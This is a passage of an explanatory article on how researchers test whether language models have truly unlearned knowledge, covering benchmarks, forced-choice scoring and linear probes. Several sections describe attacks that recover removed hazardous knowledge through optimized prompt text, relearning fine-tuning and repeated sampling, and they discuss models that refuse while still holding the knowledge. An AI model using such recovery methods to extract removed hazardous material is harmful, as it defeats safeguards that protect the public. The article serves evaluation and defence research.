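# Linear probes and forced-choice tests of unlearned knowledge in language models

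## What unlearning is meant to remove and what questioning can show

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Privacy law was an early motive, since regulations such as the European Union's GDPR require deletion of personal data on request. Copyright lawsuits added another, and some developers now want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Testers usually check unlearning by asking the model about the removed material and judging the text it writes. But a model can stop giving an answer without having lost it, so researchers also use two tests that don't rely on written answers. A forced-choice test makes the model pick one of several given answers, with no way to refuse. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal vectors.

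The forget set is the data whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge should stay. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Unlearning is needed because retraining a large model this way takes a lot of compute. For the same reason, researchers work on a small scale to build a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. They fine-tune one copy of a base model on new material that includes the forget set, and another copy, the reference, on the same material without it. The reference's test score, often well above zero, is the baseline for a model that never had the knowledge. Residual knowledge is whatever forget-set information a tester can still recover beyond that baseline.

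### From a question to an answer

Suppose a developer trains a model on a made-up biography of a novelist, Oda Brenwick, which says that she played the cello. Brenwick appears in no other text, so the model could only have learned this from the biography. The developer then tries to remove the fact from the model and tests the result by asking which instrument Oda Brenwick played.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Each token's vector draws on the tokens before it, so the vector at the end of the question can carry information about the whole question and what the weights supply in response, including the cello. In the notation of *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a linear map, V = WR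 + b, then turns the last hidden state R into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by the sum of all the exponentials. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose only four tokens matter, with logits of 6 for "cello", 3 for "flute", 3 for "harp" and 2 for "trumpet". Softmax gives "cello" a probability of about 0.89, "flute" and "harp" about 0.04 each, and "trumpet" about 0.02. Someone who questions the model sees only the word "cello", not the logits or probabilities.

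### How unlearning methods change the model

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making "cello" a less likely answer to the question. The gradient stays strong even after the answer has become improbable, and the model soon starts producing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Their negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes this by multiplying each gradient by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one and β is an adjustable constant. This factor starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely.

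Other methods train the model towards a replacement. The best-known case is Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's "Who's Harry Potter" model, which Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) re-examined in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the books. Substitute text about Brenwick might give her a flute.

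The replacement can also be a refusal. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *TOFU*, pairing each forget-set question with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and training the model on those pairs together with the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states instead of targeting its answers. It pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces towards a random direction, while a second loss term keeps those of ordinary text near their original values. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the push for ignoring which features carry the knowledge.

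### Three benchmarks

TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Its central score, the truth ratio, is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, all adjusted for answer length. If the model gives the paraphrase "Brenwick's instrument was the cello" an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong versions 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25. Any ratio below 1 means that the model gives the correct answer a higher adjusted probability than the wrong ones get on average. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios for the whole forget set, both from the unlearned model and from a reference model never trained on that set. They compare the two with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, and call the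 p-value the "forget quality". A high value means only that the test detected no difference, which doesn't show that there is none. On the easiest task, forgetting 2 authors, none of their four baseline methods got a Llama-2 model above 0.01. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses forget quality and computes it over all removal requests together, so the score falls if information deleted early on resurfaces.

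*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including how closely the model continues a passage from the forget set and how well it answers questions about that set. Both scores count the overlap of words with the true text. On the news articles, the question score was 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the never-trained reference. Zero is the wrong target because a model that never saw an article still produces some of the right words. Gradient ascent did reach 0.0, but it also scored 0.0 on questions about the retain set, so it had wrecked the model. NPO combined with training on the retain set failed differently. Its continuation score fell to 1.2 while its question score stayed at 54.6, so the model had lost the wording of the articles but could still answer questions about them.

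MUSE also measures privacy leakage, which is whether an outsider can detect from the model's loss that the forget set was in the training data. The score is the relative difference between a detector's success on the unlearned model and its success on a reference model never trained on the forget set, so the ideal is zero. Raising the loss too far also counts as a failure, because an abnormally high loss on a text is another sign that the text was in the training data. On the MUSE news data, *GROM* (2026) reports a score of -3.80 for its method of the same name and scores above 100 for NPO and a variant of gradient ascent.

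WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its published version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and introduces the unlearning method RMU. An earlier version with the same title, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, which makes WMDP a forced-choice test. Models acquire the hazardous knowledge from their original training data, so a comparison model that never saw it would be expensive to train, and the usual target is instead the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing.

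### Three different claims about a forgotten fact

"The model has forgotten Brenwick's cello" can mean that the model does not output the fact, that nobody can read the fact from its hidden states, or that the fact is not in its weights. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence of another.

A model that no longer outputs an answer may still hold it in its hidden states. One reason is that softmax cancels any change that raises every logit by the same amount. If we add 5 to each of the four logits above, "cello" still gets 0.89. A hidden state could therefore carry the name of the instrument along a direction that has this effect without changing the text. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove more generally that the output can hold no information about the answer while the hidden state holds an arbitrarily large amount. The proof shows only that this is possible. As evidence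 that training methods cause it, they offer measurements and one example from MUSE. The question was about the year of Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, which was 2005. After NPO the model wrote 2004, but a generative decoder, an output layer the researchers had trained to write out answers from hidden states, gave 2005 from a layer slightly below the top. The decoder could have produced the right year by luck, so this example is more an illustration than proof.

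It is no safer to infer that a fact is gone from the weights because it is missing from the hidden states. Hidden states depend on the prompt, so a fact may be absent from them for one question and present for another. The fact may also return after a relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the model on data that do not contain it. And failing to read a fact from the hidden states shows only that the particular method used could not read it.

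### Why wrong, evasive and garbled answers all pass

After unlearning, a model asked about Brenwick's instrument might answer "flute", say that it does not know, or repeat the same syllable forty times. A grader who only looks for "cello" would count all three as successful unlearning.

The wrong answer may come from substitute text that taught the model to give it, or it may be a side effect of suppression. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that lower the logits of one answer don't constrain which other tokens gain probability, so any plausible rival can gain it. Suppose the logits are now 2.9 for "cello", 3 for "flute", 1 for "harp" and 0 for "trumpet". A model that always picks the most probable token writes "flute", though the probabilities are close, at 0.48 for "flute" and 0.43 for "cello". Maini and colleagues call it an "illusion of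 forgetting" when the written answer becomes wrong but the probability of the right one has not changed. A model that was never trained on text about Brenwick might also guess "flute".

Refusals are hardly better evidence that knowledge has been removed. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a refusal-trained model that declined a large share of questions on hazardous biology but still scored high on the multiple-choice version. They call this masked knowledge. They also asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew over heart risks. The RMU model made up a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated odd tokens. Garbled output like the NPO model's can mean that the model can no longer produce this one answer, or that it has stopped working in general. Only questions about material it was meant to retain can distinguish the two.

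Results also depend on the form of the questions. On its makers' test of how well a model continues Harry Potter passages, the "Who's Harry Potter" model scored 77 per cent lower than the original. But when Lynch and colleagues gave both models short-answer trivia about the books, the unlearned model did slightly better. Questioning can therefore prove that knowledge remains, if the model answers correctly more often than the reference model that was never trained on the material, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

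### Who can run which test, and how much removal is enough

| Access | What the tester sees | Tests within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written answers | Questioning, with repeats and rewordings |
| Text and logits | Also the scores of possible next tokens | Forced-choice tests |
| Weights | Also the hidden states at every layer | Linear probes, generative decoders, relearning tests |

A user with only text access can type out four options and ask for a letter, but the model may decline to choose. The user can also ask the same question many times. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues compared an NPO model with the original and found leakage scores over 64 sampled answers of 75.9 for the NPO model and 84.3 for the original, so repeated sampling recovered most of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

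There is a fair case that blocking the answer is enough for a hosted model, which people reach only through the provider's interface. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker there gets tokens and logits but no hidden states, and that knowledge the attacker cannot extract does no harm. Some providers could leave the weights unchanged and use a filter that recognises sensitive questions and triggers a refusal. Yang and colleagues grant that this best preserves the model's other abilities, but object that the knowledge stays intact behind the filter, where a new attack may reach it.

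Releasing a model's weights changes what unlearning must achieve, because anyone who downloads them can read the hidden states and train the model further. A duty to delete personal data also changes the requirement, because the person's claim is that the data should be gone regardless of who has access to the model. Maini and colleagues say that unlearning by prompt alone gives no real privacy in the sense of the right to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues note that data owners may also expect nobody to be able to probe their information from a model's internal activations. MUSE does not test this. Benchmarks cannot determine how far the law applies to a model's weights.

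Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which makes hosted models more like released ones. Li and colleagues include harmful fine-tuning through such an interface among the attacks that unlearning has to withstand. These customers cannot see the model's hidden states but can still try to train the missing answer back in, so blocking the answer is not enough for these providers.

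## How a forced-choice test is built and scored

A forced-choice test on Oda Brenwick gives the model four instruments and records which one it ranks highest. The tester writes a question, picks wrong options to accompany the right one, puts them all into a prompt, computes a score for each option and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right option scores highest. Two testers who make different choices in these steps can get results tens of points apart from the same model.

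### Writing the question and the options

Ideally, the model could answer the question only by using knowledge from the forget set. Brenwick's instrument meets that condition, but real material is rarely so separate from the model's other knowledge. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark called SciUnlearn from the claims of published papers, some of them since retracted. One question is about what happens when researchers fine-tune a multilingual model that ranks job skills on English job titles alone. The options are that results improve in all languages, improve in English and worsen in the others, worsen in English and improve in the others, or stay the same. Someone who had never seen the paper could work out that English probably gains and the other languages lose. Paul and colleagues accept that a model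 can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by reasoning or by using surface cues.

The wrong options should be the same kind of thing as the right one, and about as long and familiar. They also determine how much information the model needs to answer correctly. Suppose a model has retained only that Brenwick played a stringed instrument. Given cello, flute, harp and trumpet, it can rule out the flute and the trumpet but must guess between the other two, so it will be right half the time. If the tester replaces the harp with a drum, the same model will be right every time.

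The number of options sets the chance level, which is 25 per cent when there are four. *ICCU* (2026), which tests an unlearning method on WMDP, skips questions with more than four options to keep the set of possible answers fixed.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a common prompt template. The prompt starts with a line that gives the subject, followed by the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". It contains no solved examples. The model's next token should then be a letter.

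### Scoring the options

In symbols, WMDP's usual rule is

choice = argmax z(ℓ), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D}

Here z(ℓ) is the logit of letter ℓ at the point where the answer would begin, and argmax picks the letter with the largest logit. The rule needs only one pass through the model. It compares only the four letters, so it still gives a result when the model would have written a refusal or gibberish. This matters for RMU models, whose written replies are often malformed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports 14 per cent accuracy from an RMU model's written replies and 30 per cent from its letter logits.

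*ICCU* also uses a version with a fifth option, E, which the model should choose if the question matches one of a list of refusal rules. This restores the model's ability to refuse. If the model chooses E, the tester learns that it applied a rule, but not how it ranks A to D.

Alternatively, the tester can leave the options out of the prompt and measure how probable the text of each one is as an answer. For a question q and an option a made of n tokens, the summed log-probability is

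S(a) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

and the length-normalized version is S(a)/n. The sum is the log-probability that the model writes exactly this answer. It works against long options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing by n corrects for this but favours options whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose the tester replaces the trumpet with a French horn. "Cello" is a single token with log-probability -3. "French" gets -3.5, and "horn", which nearly always follows it here, gets -0.1. The sums are -3 for the cello and -3.6 for the French horn, so the cello wins. The averages are -3 and -1.8, so the French horn wins. The model is the same in both cases.

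Neither the sum nor the average is right for every test. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) used sums for number patterns and averages for word problems whose answers differed in length.

Accuracy records only whether the right option won. The margin records by how much. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, define it as

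m = s(correct option) − max s(wrong option)

where s is the log-probability of the option's letter. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the same result as subtracting the logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. The formula works for answer texts too. When the logits were 6 for "cello", 3 for "flute" and "harp" and 2 for "trumpet", the margin was 3. After the suppression described earlier, with 2.9 for "cello" and 3 for "flute", it was -0.1. A margin of -0.1 and a margin of -4 both count as wrong answers, though in the first case the cello has only just lost.

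TOFU's truth ratio compares the right answer with the average probability of the wrong answers, not with the most probable wrong answer. Liu and colleagues confirmed with TOFU's creators that this average should be a geometric mean. The ratio can therefore favour the right answer even when a forced choice would pick a wrong one. For example, if the right answer has an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones have 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the geometric mean of the wrong ones is 0.17. The truth ratio is then 0.43, well below 1, but a forced choice would pick the wrong answer with 0.5.

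### Why choosing reveals more than answering

Suppose that after unlearning, the answer "cello" has a probability of 0.02, each of the three wrong instruments has 0.005, and a refusal has 0.9. Other text shares the remaining 0.065. A model that always writes its most probable answer will refuse every time. If the tester compares only the four instruments, "cello" wins because its probability is four times that of each alternative. The margin is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. More refusal training might raise the probability of a refusal to 0.99 and divide everything else by ten. "Cello" would then have 0.002 and each wrong instrument 0.0005, leaving the margin unchanged.

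Children, too, may fail a task because they misunderstand the question or cannot yet say the answer. Developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object that someone names, long before they can name it themselves. Hu and Frank applied the idea to 13 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared production, in which the model writes the answer, with forced choice. In one problem, the model has to find the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when the two prices add up to $13. To pass the forced-choice version, a model only had to give the correct $1.50 a higher average log-probability than the tempting $3.

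On number patterns, forced choice gave higher accuracy than production, and the gap was larger for smaller models (p = 0.009). The word problems showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested ten training checkpoints of OLMo 7B. On number patterns, its forced-choice accuracy rose earlier than its production accuracy.

Guessing probably explains part of this. A model with no knowledge of the answer will pick the right one of two options about half the time, but it will rarely write the right answer by luck. Showing options can therefore raise the weakest models' scores the most. The study did not test unlearned models, and its models had no fine-tuning that might teach them to refuse. It supports the general idea that asking a model to write its answers can miss knowledge it has, but it does not estimate how much is missed after unlearning.

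Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on profiles of fictitious people. It got 64.2 per cent of 120 forced-choice questions right. They then told the model to answer "I don't know", without changing its weights, so its knowledge was intact. When it could write anything, it refused all 120 questions. When it had to pick a letter, it got 43.3 per cent right, which was far more than guessing would give but 21 points below its original score. A fall in forced-choice accuracy therefore does not directly measure how much knowledge a model has lost.

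Models can also do better at production than at forced choice. Hu and Frank note that West and colleagues found this across a range of models and tasks, and suggest it may be because the tests included wrong options designed to be hard to reject. A model might readily produce "cello" but be less reliable at choosing it over "viola da gamba" when given both. A tester looking for residual knowledge should therefore use both kinds of test, since either can detect knowledge that the other misses.

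### Accuracy as signal detection

Accuracy depends on the number of options as well as on the knowledge in the model. Signal detection theory, which is used in psychology, separates these two effects. It assumes that each option produces some strength of evidence and that the model picks the option with the strongest evidence. In the equal-variance normal model, the strength of a wrong option follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength of the right option follows a normal distribution with mean d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and the same standard deviation. The larger d′ is, the better the model distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones.

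With two options, the model is right when the right option's strength exceeds the wrong one's. The difference between two independent strengths has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. This gives

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A d′ of 0 gives 50 per cent, a d′ of 1 gives 76 per cent and a d′ of 2 gives 92 per cent. With four options, a d′ of 1 gives only about 55 per cent, because three wrong options have a chance to beat the right one. A model that scores 76 per cent on a two-option test may therefore know no more than one that scores 55 per cent on a four-option test.

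The proportion correct on a two-option test also equals the area under the ROC curve, which comes from a test where the tester shows the model one answer at a time and asks whether it is true. The model accepts an answer if the strength of evidence for it passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has stronger evidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, and a two-option test measures the same probability.

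This explains why a model that rarely accepts any answer can still do well when it has to choose. A model with a d′ of 1 and a very high threshold of 3 accepts only 2.3 per cent of right answers and 0.1 per cent of wrong ones, so a tester who asks about one answer at a time will think that it knows almost nothing. When the same model has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, it is right 76 per cent of the time, because the comparison does not use the threshold.

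The link to the ROC curve also holds for non-normal distributions. But both results assume that the two strengths are independent and that an option's position or letter doesn't affect the model's choice.

### Preference for a letter or position

Suppose the model gives the cello a score of 3 and each wrong instrument a score of 2 based on content, but adds 1.5 to whichever instrument appears as option A. The table shows the results as the tester moves each instrument through all four positions.

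| Order of options | A | B | C | D | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, flute, harp, trumpet | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Cello |
| Trumpet, cello, flute, harp | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Trumpet |
| Harp, trumpet, cello, flute | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Harp |
| Flute, harp, trumpet, cello | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Flute |

The model answers correctly in one order out of four, the same as guessing, although the cello scores highest on content every time. A tester who used only the first order would measure 100 per cent accuracy, and one who used only the last would measure zero. Averaging accuracy over the four orders stops the result from depending on where the right answer is placed, but it does not reveal the cello's advantage on content. Averaging each instrument's score over the four orders does reveal it, because the cello averages 3.375 and each of the others 2.375, a difference equal to its full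 content advantage of 1.

Chen and colleagues used both corrections. After they applied their unlearning method, the vision-language model scored 15.8 per cent with the options in their original order, which might suggest that it had learned to avoid the right answer. When they moved every option through all four positions, average accuracy was 27.7 per cent, close to chance. When they instead subtracted the typical advantage of each letter before ranking the options, accuracy was 30.0 per cent. The original model's accuracy also depended on position, falling from 64.2 to 56.0 per cent when they averaged over positions.

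Paul and colleagues tested 10 SciUnlearn questions with the four options in all 24 possible orders, which gave 240 variants. Before unlearning, their OLMo model got 227 right, or 94.6 per cent. A model that always chose the same letter would have got 60 right, so a fixed letter preference cannot explain the result. The high starting score is less surprising because Paul and colleagues had used the same model to check the benchmark's questions and answers.

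After unlearning, the model got 114 right, or 47.5 per cent. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning weakened the model's access to the claims, and argue that a change in position preference probably does not fully explain the fall. They say accuracy fell at every position, but they give only the totals. Counts by position would help because, as the table shows, a new preference for one letter can reduce accuracy over all orders even if the model's ranking of the contents has not changed.

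The totals also don't show how the 114 correct answers divide among the questions. The model might answer about five of the ten questions correctly in nearly every order and fail on the rest, which would mean that unlearning removed some claims and missed others. Or it might answer every question correctly in about half of the orders, which would mean that unlearning weakened all the claims.

Nor are 240 variants of 10 questions the same as 240 independent trials. If a model knows a claim, it will probably be right in many of that question's 24 orders, so the later orders add little information. A standard formula for the effective number of trials is

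n_eff = 240/(1 + 23ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on two orders of the same question. If ρ is 0, all 240 trials count. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 19, and if it is 1, they are worth 10. The standard error of the 47.5 per cent is about 3 percentage points with 240 independent trials but about 16 with 10. The fall from 94.6 per cent is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the exact level after unlearning is very uncertain. More questions would reduce that uncertainty much better than more orders.

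### Options that give the answer away

Changing the order of the options does not help when the right one stands out for a reason other than its position. Question writers often add detail to make the right answer strictly correct and leave the wrong ones short, which makes the right answer the longest in all 24 orders.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports signs of this in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The researchers examined 28 questions to see where an attack on unlearned models brought accuracy back up. The right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, but in only one of the other 7 (14 per cent). So the attack may have partly restored a habit of picking the most detailed option, rather than knowledge. The evidence is thin because the sample is small and the idea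 came from the same questions, after the researchers asked a Claude model to look for patterns in them and it pointed to detailed and specific answers. Running the test with only the answer options would show more directly how much they give away.

Scoring by answer text avoids showing the options side by side, so the model cannot compare their lengths. But length still affects the score, in a way that depends on whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged. How common an answer is also affects the score. "Piano" may score higher than "cello" only because more of the musicians in the training data play the piano.

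### Wording and format

Unlearning can also be limited to the wording used in training. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, with different wordings and formats, and trained the model to forget only one set. On computer science papers, OLMo began with 94.2 per cent exact matches on the targeted set and 89.2 per cent on the other. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered the first score to 58.2 per cent but the second only to 88.2 per cent. A test that repeated the training questions would have greatly overstated how much the model had forgotten.

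Forgetting did carry over to untargeted questions in some runs with a Llama model. On medical claims, NPO with retain-set training cut exact matches from 71.9 to 26.7 per cent on the targeted questions and from 56.5 to 15.4 per cent on the others. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.8 to 47.3, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage to the model.

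The scoring rule can change the result even when the question stays the same. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to bring back unlearned biology knowledge by adding optimized text to the prompt. Accuracy reached 53.9 per cent when they scored the letters, but 26.3 per cent when they judged the answers that the model wrote. After brief fine-tuning, letter scores also tended to return to the original model's level, while scores based on the answer text did not, especially for NPO. The added text or training may have improved the model's handling of lettered questions without restoring the knowledge, or the knowledge may have been there and only the easier test could detect it. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

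Feng and colleagues also compared RMU and NPO by measuring how often adding a short text to a WMDP question could produce the right answer. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, both methods reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. A ranking of the two methods from any one of these tests would not carry over to the others, so they recommend that researchers publish results for several answer formats together.

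## How a linear probe reads hidden states

A linear probe uses a model's hidden states directly, bypassing the output layer that questioning and forced-choice tests depend on. The tester runs the unlearned model on labelled texts, saves its hidden states and trains a separate linear classifier to predict the labels from them. The model's weights stay frozen. If the classifier beats chance on texts outside its training data, the hidden states carry information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

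### Training and scoring a probe

Training a probe takes more than a single fact about Oda Brenwick, so suppose the forget set holds biographies of 500 made-up novelists, each of whom played an instrument. For each novelist, the tester writes two short texts that pair the question about the instrument with either the right answer or a wrong one. The tester labels the texts with right answers 1 and the others 0, then runs all 1,000 through the unlearned model and saves one hidden state from each, for example the vector for the last token in layer 20.

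The tester trains the probe on 400 of the novelists and keeps the other 100, including Brenwick, for scoring. The probe's training data doesn't include the fact that Brenwick played the cello. Apart from luck and clues in the wording, the probe can identify the right answer about her only if hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in a similar way for different people.

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

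p(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight. If w·h + b is 0, the probe gives a probability of 0.5 that the answer is right. If it is 2, the probability is 0.88. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

where n is the number of training texts and yᵢ is the label of text i. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true label. The last term, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. When there are more than two labels, the tester uses softmax regression, which has a separate w and b for each label.

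*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its answers, standardizes the hidden states before this step so that every entry has the same average and spread. Otherwise, an entry with large values would need only a small weight, and the penalty on large weights would have little effect on it.

The tester can report accuracy on the held-out texts or the area under the ROC curve, computed from the probe's scores. *LUMOS* uses this area to choose a layer but reports the average probe score of the right answers. An average of 0.7, for example, means little unless the wrong answers score lower.

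Accuracy also sets a minimum for how much information the hidden states hold. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, appeal to Fano's inequality for this. The simplified form they print has no force with two labels, because its lower limit on the error rate is never above zero, but the full inequality does the job. If the two labels are equally common and the probe's error rate is e, the hidden state carries at least

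1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. An error rate of 10 per cent implies at least 0.53 bits, and one of 24 per cent about 0.2. At 50 per cent the minimum is zero, which leaves the true amount open, since a different classifier might do better on the same vectors.

### Choices that change the result

The choice of layer can decide whether a probe finds anything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) probed Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had not gone through unlearning, while it judged whether items were valid. Up to layer 4, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.50 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. It rose through the middle of the network and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, found similar accuracy at most layers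 except the very early and very late ones, and chose the fifth from the end. Trying every layer and reporting the best test score tends to overstate the result, so *LUMOS* picks its layer on separate development data.

The choice of token also affects what a probe can read. At the end of the question, the hidden state may hold whatever the model has retrieved about Brenwick's instrument. After a candidate answer, it may also hold the result of comparing that answer with what the model knows. For two larger models, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* read the last token of the prompt and also ran the probe at layer 0, before the model had combined information from different tokens. The area at layer 0 was exactly 0.500, as expected if every prompt ended in the same token. Any signal at later layers therefore came from the model's processing of the rest of the prompt.

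Linear probes are often trained on too few examples. A hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 4,096 entries. With only 800 training texts, a probe can nearly always reproduce the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random, so accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that the hidden states contain the information. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas dealt with this by penalizing large weights and by using a validation set to decide when to stop training. A probe can still score low when the information is there, either because the penalty is too weak and the probe fits accidental patterns in the training texts, or because it is too strong and shrinks every weight until the probe can hardly tell texts apart.

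The tester must also choose which facts to train the probe on. In the example, the probe learned from forgotten novelists and was scored on other forgotten novelists, but it could learn from retained novelists instead. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) did the equivalent with an artificial grammar, in which a symbol can expand into other symbols according to several rules. The researchers trained the probe to identify a symbol in strings that used only rules the model was meant to keep. They then expanded that symbol with a deleted rule instead and tested whether the probe could still identify it.

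Training the probe only on retained material makes a high score more convincing, because the probe was never trained on a deleted rule. But it also makes a low score harder to interpret, because the probe succeeds only if the model still represents the deleted material and represents it the same way as the retained material. For example, unlearning might move the information about Brenwick's cello to a different direction without erasing it. A probe trained on retained novelists would then miss the information, while one trained on forgotten novelists would find it.

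### What different probes predict

An option probe predicts which letter is correct in a multiple-choice question. The tester shows the model questions with four lettered options, saves the hidden state just before each answer, and fits a softmax regression to these states with the labels A, B, C and D. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that Li and colleagues checked RMU this way. If the tester varies which letter is right, option B may be the cello in one question and the flute in the next. The probe can then succeed only if the model has already matched its knowledge to a letter, so it will fail on a model that still holds the fact but no longer does the matching.

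Liu and colleagues trained a similar four-way probe on half of their questions and scored it on the rest, but they used the model's output logits as input instead of hidden states. In their threat model, users of a hosted model can see the logits of output tokens, so they could train such a probe without the weights, though it would test only the information that reaches the output layer.

Like the probe for the 500 novelists, a truth probe classifies a question joined to one candidate answer as true or false. Because the answer is already in the text, the model does not have to produce it or match it to an option letter. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Azaria and Mitchell in which such a probe distinguished true from false statements with average accuracy of 71 to 83 per cent.

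The wrong answers must be chosen as carefully as in a forced-choice test. *LUMOS* uses the model's own mistakes where it can, and otherwise the remaining options. The model's own mistakes are at least plausible to it, so a probe cannot do well just by detecting nonsense.

A truth probe can also rank answers. For a right answer a and a wrong answer a′ to question q, the probe prefers the right one if

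w·h(q, a) > w·h(q, a′)

The constant b cancels because it adds the same amount to both sides. This makes the comparison a forced choice on hidden states. Suppose the probe gives the cello 0.40, the flute 0.30, the harp 0.20 and the trumpet 0.45, and the cello is the correct answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would classify all four answers as wrong. But it scores the cello above two of the three wrong answers, so it gets two of the three pairs right.

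*Inside-Out* (2025) defines how well a model knows a fact as this share of correctly ranked pairs. The researchers had models write 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked each as correct or incorrect. They then compared a score computed from hidden states with scores computed from outputs, such as the likelihood of the answer's tokens. Across three models, the internal score measured 40 per cent more knowledge on average. They define hidden knowledge as the existence of an internal function that ranks answers better than any external one. An experiment can test only some external functions, so a better one could shrink the difference. The study did not involve unlearning, but it supports using a truth probe to look for knowledge that doesn't show in the output.

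Researchers disagree about what truth probes detect. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes two groups of studies. One found signals of correctness in hidden states even when the model's written answer was wrong. The other attributes such results to features of the questions and answers. In one of the sceptical studies, when models retrieved a wrong fact, their hidden states looked the same as those behind correct answers. A probe may therefore be reading the model's confidence in an answer. That confidence would still count as a trace of an unlearned fact if the model were reliably more confident about the cello than about the other instruments.

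A contrast probe learns without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022 under the name contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of texts of which exactly one is true, such as a statement and its negation, or a question joined to each of its only two options. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, the loss for the pair is

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

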